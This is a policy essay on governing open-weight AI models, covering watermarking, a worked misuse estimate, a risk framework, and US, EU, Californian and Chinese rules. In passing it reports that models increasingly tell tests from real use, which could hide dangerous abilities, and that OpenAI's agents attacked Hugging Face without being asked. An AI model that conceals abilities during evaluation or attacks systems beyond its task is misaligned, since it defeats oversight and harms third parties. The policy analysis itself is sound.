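A company can watermark every answer it sells by running the model with software that makes certain words more likely. Someone with the weights can run the model with ordinary software that doesn't do this. Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights, but fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove it. Watermarks are therefore most useful for labelling the output of people who aren't trying to hide anything.

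### A dangerous ability discovered after a month

Suppose two companies launch equally capable models on 1 March, one closed and one open-weight. On 1 April, researchers find that both models can turn a public security fix into a working attack, an ability that neither company's tests had revealed. Each month, 20 people try to misuse it, and each company takes a week to respond.

The company with the closed model blocks such requests for everyone or goes back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. By then there have been about 25 attempts. The company's logs may show who made them, so it can ban those users and perhaps warn their targets.

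The other company publishes a safer version and gets hosting sites to delete the old one. It has also had about 25 attempts, but has no record of those that used downloaded copies. If deletion deters 80% of later attempts, four a month continue. By the following March, the total is

25 + 4 × 10.75 = 68.

Without deletion, it would have been 240. Removing a model from hosting sites can therefore prevent a lot of misuse, even though it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. But the people it fails to stop are probably the most determined.

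These numbers are only an illustration, and they hold only if the closed company's block works perfectly and attackers have no good substitute. If another open-weight model with the same ability is already available, people who lose access to the closed model can switch to it.

The second company could have avoided most of the problem by selling access to its model for two months before publishing the weights. The researchers would then have found the dangerous ability while the company could still decide to withhold the weights.

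### Testing, staging and outside defences

For an open-weight model, testing before release has to replace much of what a closed lab can do afterwards. The tests need to cover what a skilled group could do with the weights, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. The framework also recommends that auditors get full access to the weights and that developers test again after any important change to the training data, methods or design. But no test finds everything, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

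Staged release, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, gives people more time to find problems that the tests missed. It helps only if people look hard for them during the early stages and the developer is willing to cancel the final one. Epoch's Firefox experiment came after Z.ai had published the weights, but a similar experiment during the earlier stages could have informed the company's decision to publish them.

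Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope can prohibit models altered for harmful purposes. Enforcing such rules is harder, as Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people showed. Restrictions in a model's original licence also often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy.

Cloud providers have some power over people who want to run the largest models, because few individuals own ten data-centre chips. They could check customers' identities and look for signs of an attack. But a customer who rents a whole machine controls the software on it, so the provider sees less than a company that runs the model itself. Better consumer hardware is also weakening this control. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026).

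Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including the DNA screening and stockpiles that Toner recommends. Organisations can also divide their networks so that an intruder can't reach everything, and keep backups offline to recover without paying a ransom. Bengio and colleagues call society's current efforts uneven and largely untested. They mention industry-linked funding commitments in the tens of millions of dollars, while planned investment in data centres is in the hundreds of billions.

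Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, argues that open-source maintainers outside the labs' special access programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can train open-weight models to look for them. This is a good reason to give maintainers wider access to strong closed models, but a weaker reason to publish their weights, since a supervised service could find the same bugs.

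### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, gives developers a procedure for deciding when and how to publish weights. Its authors work at Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. It covers only models near the frontier in risky fields and supplements a more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

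The procedure has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process. To set a threshold, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do at worst and how well society could cope. They then place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
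|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, limit access to approved people, or offer a service while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

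The general framework controls yellow-zone risks by checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where the model runs. A developer can't rely on any of these after publishing the weights. The open-weight framework therefore sets lower limits, so an ability that is tolerable in a closed model can be too dangerous in a downloadable one. It also bases its assessment on what a well-resourced group could do with the model after fine-tuning it, while a closed lab can assess the whole system, including its safeguards.

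If someone discovers a red-zone ability after release, a closed lab can suspend the model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to turn to hosting sites, cloud companies and society's other defences. Developers should also review their thresholds periodically, in case risk has accumulated over several releases.

The framework doesn't cover the risk of humans losing control of AI, because no substantial evidence was found that publishing weights makes this risk worse than releasing a closed model does. The plan is to add it if such evidence appears.

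This procedure is sensible, but it leaves the developer a lot of discretion. The four considerations have no numerical weights, and no outside body decides which zone a model belongs in. The framework also recommends less testing for models well below the closed frontier. That saves effort on harmless models, but as closed labs build stronger models, an ability that was alarming when it first appeared can fall well below the frontier without becoming any safer.

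The framework cites Z.ai's own model, GLM-5.3, as an example of staged release, yet the published model could attack Firefox. Z.ai published the weights three months before the framework came out, so the release didn't breach it. But the case suggests that following the recommended stages isn't enough unless the checks at each stage are demanding.

*Beyond the Binary* also recommends selective openness and identifies regulatory, institutional and technical gaps. The new framework is voluntary, so it can't fill the regulatory gaps.

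### Four sets of rules

No major jurisdiction bans open-weight models in general. The table compares what four sets of rules require of someone who wants to publish one.

| Rules | What they require for an open-weight release | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk also need testing, risk reduction, incident reports and computer security | The European Commission's AI Office |
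| California's SB 53 | For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a public report at release and reports of serious incidents. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and their risk assessments | The state's attorney general |
| US federal policy | No general requirement. Government testing before release is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models | Nobody |
| China's draft export controls | A simplified licence for open-source exports of listed technology, unless the technology is already public | The commerce ministry |

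The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from writing detailed technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its design. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

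Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the European limit but below California's. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch's estimate, is below both, although it rivalled OpenAI's o1. Compute is easy to check, but it misses efficient models. The Commission can add a model to the systemic-risk group on other grounds, including its capabilities.

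According to the framework, people who significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk also become responsible for it. The Commission's guidelines suggest testing whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less, so someone could make a model much more dangerous without coming near that threshold. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, restoring the missing biology knowledge took about 1/1,800 as much data as training the model had.

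The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that put models on the European market. Those whose models pose systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand information, test models, order a withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are a serious threat to a company with European customers but less so to one that only posts weights from abroad, and a withdrawal order can't delete downloaded copies.

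California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It requires the largest developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law does not let the state block a release.

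Incident reporting is less useful for open-weight models in both Europe and California. A developer that can't see how people use its model will learn of an incident only if a victim, a researcher or the police tell it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers with high revenue. Collecting that from a foreign company with no business or assets in the state would be difficult.

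### US federal policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It didn't rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan was more supportive of open models. According to Semafor, it said the government should support them and called release decisions "fundamentally up to the developer." AGORA's summary of the document, *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists evaluating foreign models among the plan's measures. CAISI has done this with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Such tests can warn defenders, but they come too late to stop the release of a model whose weights are already public.

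In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created voluntary government testing of some models, giving the government access up to 30 days before release. In August the White House privately explained the testing framework to companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework left out open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models were exempt too, according to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 that cites Bloomberg. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua (新华网), adds that open-weight models might still face review if they made a breakthrough in capability.

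The case for testing closed models first is that dangerous new abilities usually appear in them months earlier. But exempting open-weight models leaves out the releases for which an early test is most valuable, since their developers can't correct a mistake later. Outsiders also can't easily assess the exemption, because the government hasn't published the framework. Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create such a system.

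Industry pressure helps explain the exemption. At the end of July, 25 companies and other organisations signed the first version of the letter against premature restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* notes that all the model developers on that list already published weights. Chip and server makers also signed, and they sell more hardware if more organisations run their own models. Nearly all the signatories stood to gain from the policy they recommended, though that doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong.

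In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Congress may go further after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November and that new bills could still meet White House resistance.

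### How governments can reach foreign developers

The United States has no law that would let it stop a Chinese company from posting weights on a Chinese website. It can make the next model harder to build and discourage Americans from using the existing one.

By mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an emerging response that combines limits on government purchases, support for American open-weight models and defences against distillation. For example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Purchasing limits protect government offices from a model's flaws, but they don't affect a criminal who has downloaded the model.

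Controlling chip sales gives the US government more power. In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule against renting computers in other countries to get around chip restrictions. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more. The US can enforce the rule against American chip makers, so it doesn't need the cooperation of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

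The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says that the rule and the American labs' own measures threaten methods Chinese developers have long relied on. As a safety measure, however, chip controls slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and they take effect long after a company has bought its chips.

A developer's own government can act before publication. China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

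Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, which is realistic because nobody can take it back. A new open-source export of a listed technology would need a licence, through a simpler procedure than usual. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

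China could therefore require legal approval before its companies publish certain models, which the United States does not. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on what officials check. They can use export licences to keep valuable technology from rivals, and they might easily approve a model because it helps Chinese companies win foreign users. The draft also does little about misuse through a Chinese company's service. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls on developers and open-source communities to set shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses, but users can ignore the warnings.

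### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each leading company give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

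Amodei's two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could allow researchers to make AI much safer.

The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the plan into principles for legislation. It called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

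Open-weight companies could undermine such a plan if they didn't join it. In Epoch's May 2026 estimate, closed models led by 8 points on an index where the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Consider a dangerous ability that appears 14 points above the best closed model:

| | Closed labs reach it after | Open-weight companies reach it after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 months | 19 months |
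| Only closed labs halve their speed | 24 months | 19 months |
| Both halve their speed | 24 months | 38 months |

Defenders lose their seven-month head start if only the closed labs slow down, because the ability then first appears in a model that anyone can download. If everyone slows down equally, the head start doubles to 14 months. A plan that covers only closed labs could therefore make this danger worse, even if it makes the closed models safer.

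The middle row is too pessimistic if open-weight companies depend on the leaders, because they would have less to copy and distill if the leaders slowed down. The length of the delay is uncertain, since these companies seem to differ widely in how much they rely on distillation.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes restricting what foreign competitors need. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026) describes a focus on chips, distillation and safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei has "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models but did call for mandatory government tests of both open and closed models. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) adds that the November essay backs three bills meant to restrain China, including the Chip Security Act.

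Mandatory tests could still stop some releases. Even without mentioning open weights, a rule against publishing models that can build serious cyberattacks would restrict open-weight developers most, because they can't add monitoring or identity checks. This uneven effect follows from the difference in risk, but it also benefits companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic.

Chinese critics have emphasized that benefit. *我们需要警惕一种情形* (锦缎, 2026), a commentary on the news site ifeng, argues that only a few rich labs could afford the audits, licences and lawyers that the proposals would require. It predicts that American cloud companies would have to stop running open models that regulators considered unsafe, leaving customers with expensive closed ones. It also argues that this wouldn't slow the open models' progress.

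The concern about costs is reasonable, and lawmakers could reduce it by exempting small models and paying for the tests. The claim about progress is less convincing because developers that lose American customers lose income for training the next model, although those with large markets elsewhere could continue. The commentary also attributes a hidden commercial motive to Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Their financial interest makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

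Another critic, Gold (2026), proposes in *An open letter to Dario* to slow the race with a law that would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Such a law might reduce investment, since a lab couldn't charge much for a model that competitors could run the day it came out. Patience reports that open-weight models already limit what closed labs can charge.

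Gold's law would also require companies to publish the most dangerous models on the day of release, so defenders would have no head start. Because it exempts models that companies keep for internal use, labs could respond by selling less and using their best models to build better ones in private, which is the kind of progress that worries Amodei most.

Embedded evaluators are easier to reconcile with open weights. They could watch an open-weight company's training and tests as closely as a closed lab's, as long as they finished before the company published the weights. Sanfilippo proposes an international safety organisation, arguing that no single company should judge whether its own model is safe enough. For open-weight models, such a body would need the power to delay a release.

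Even a worldwide slowdown would leave published weights in circulation, and people could keep improving them with modest amounts of computing power. If every leading lab stopped training for a year, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could still become more capable. This is consistent with Barnett's finding that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow new techniques dramatically.
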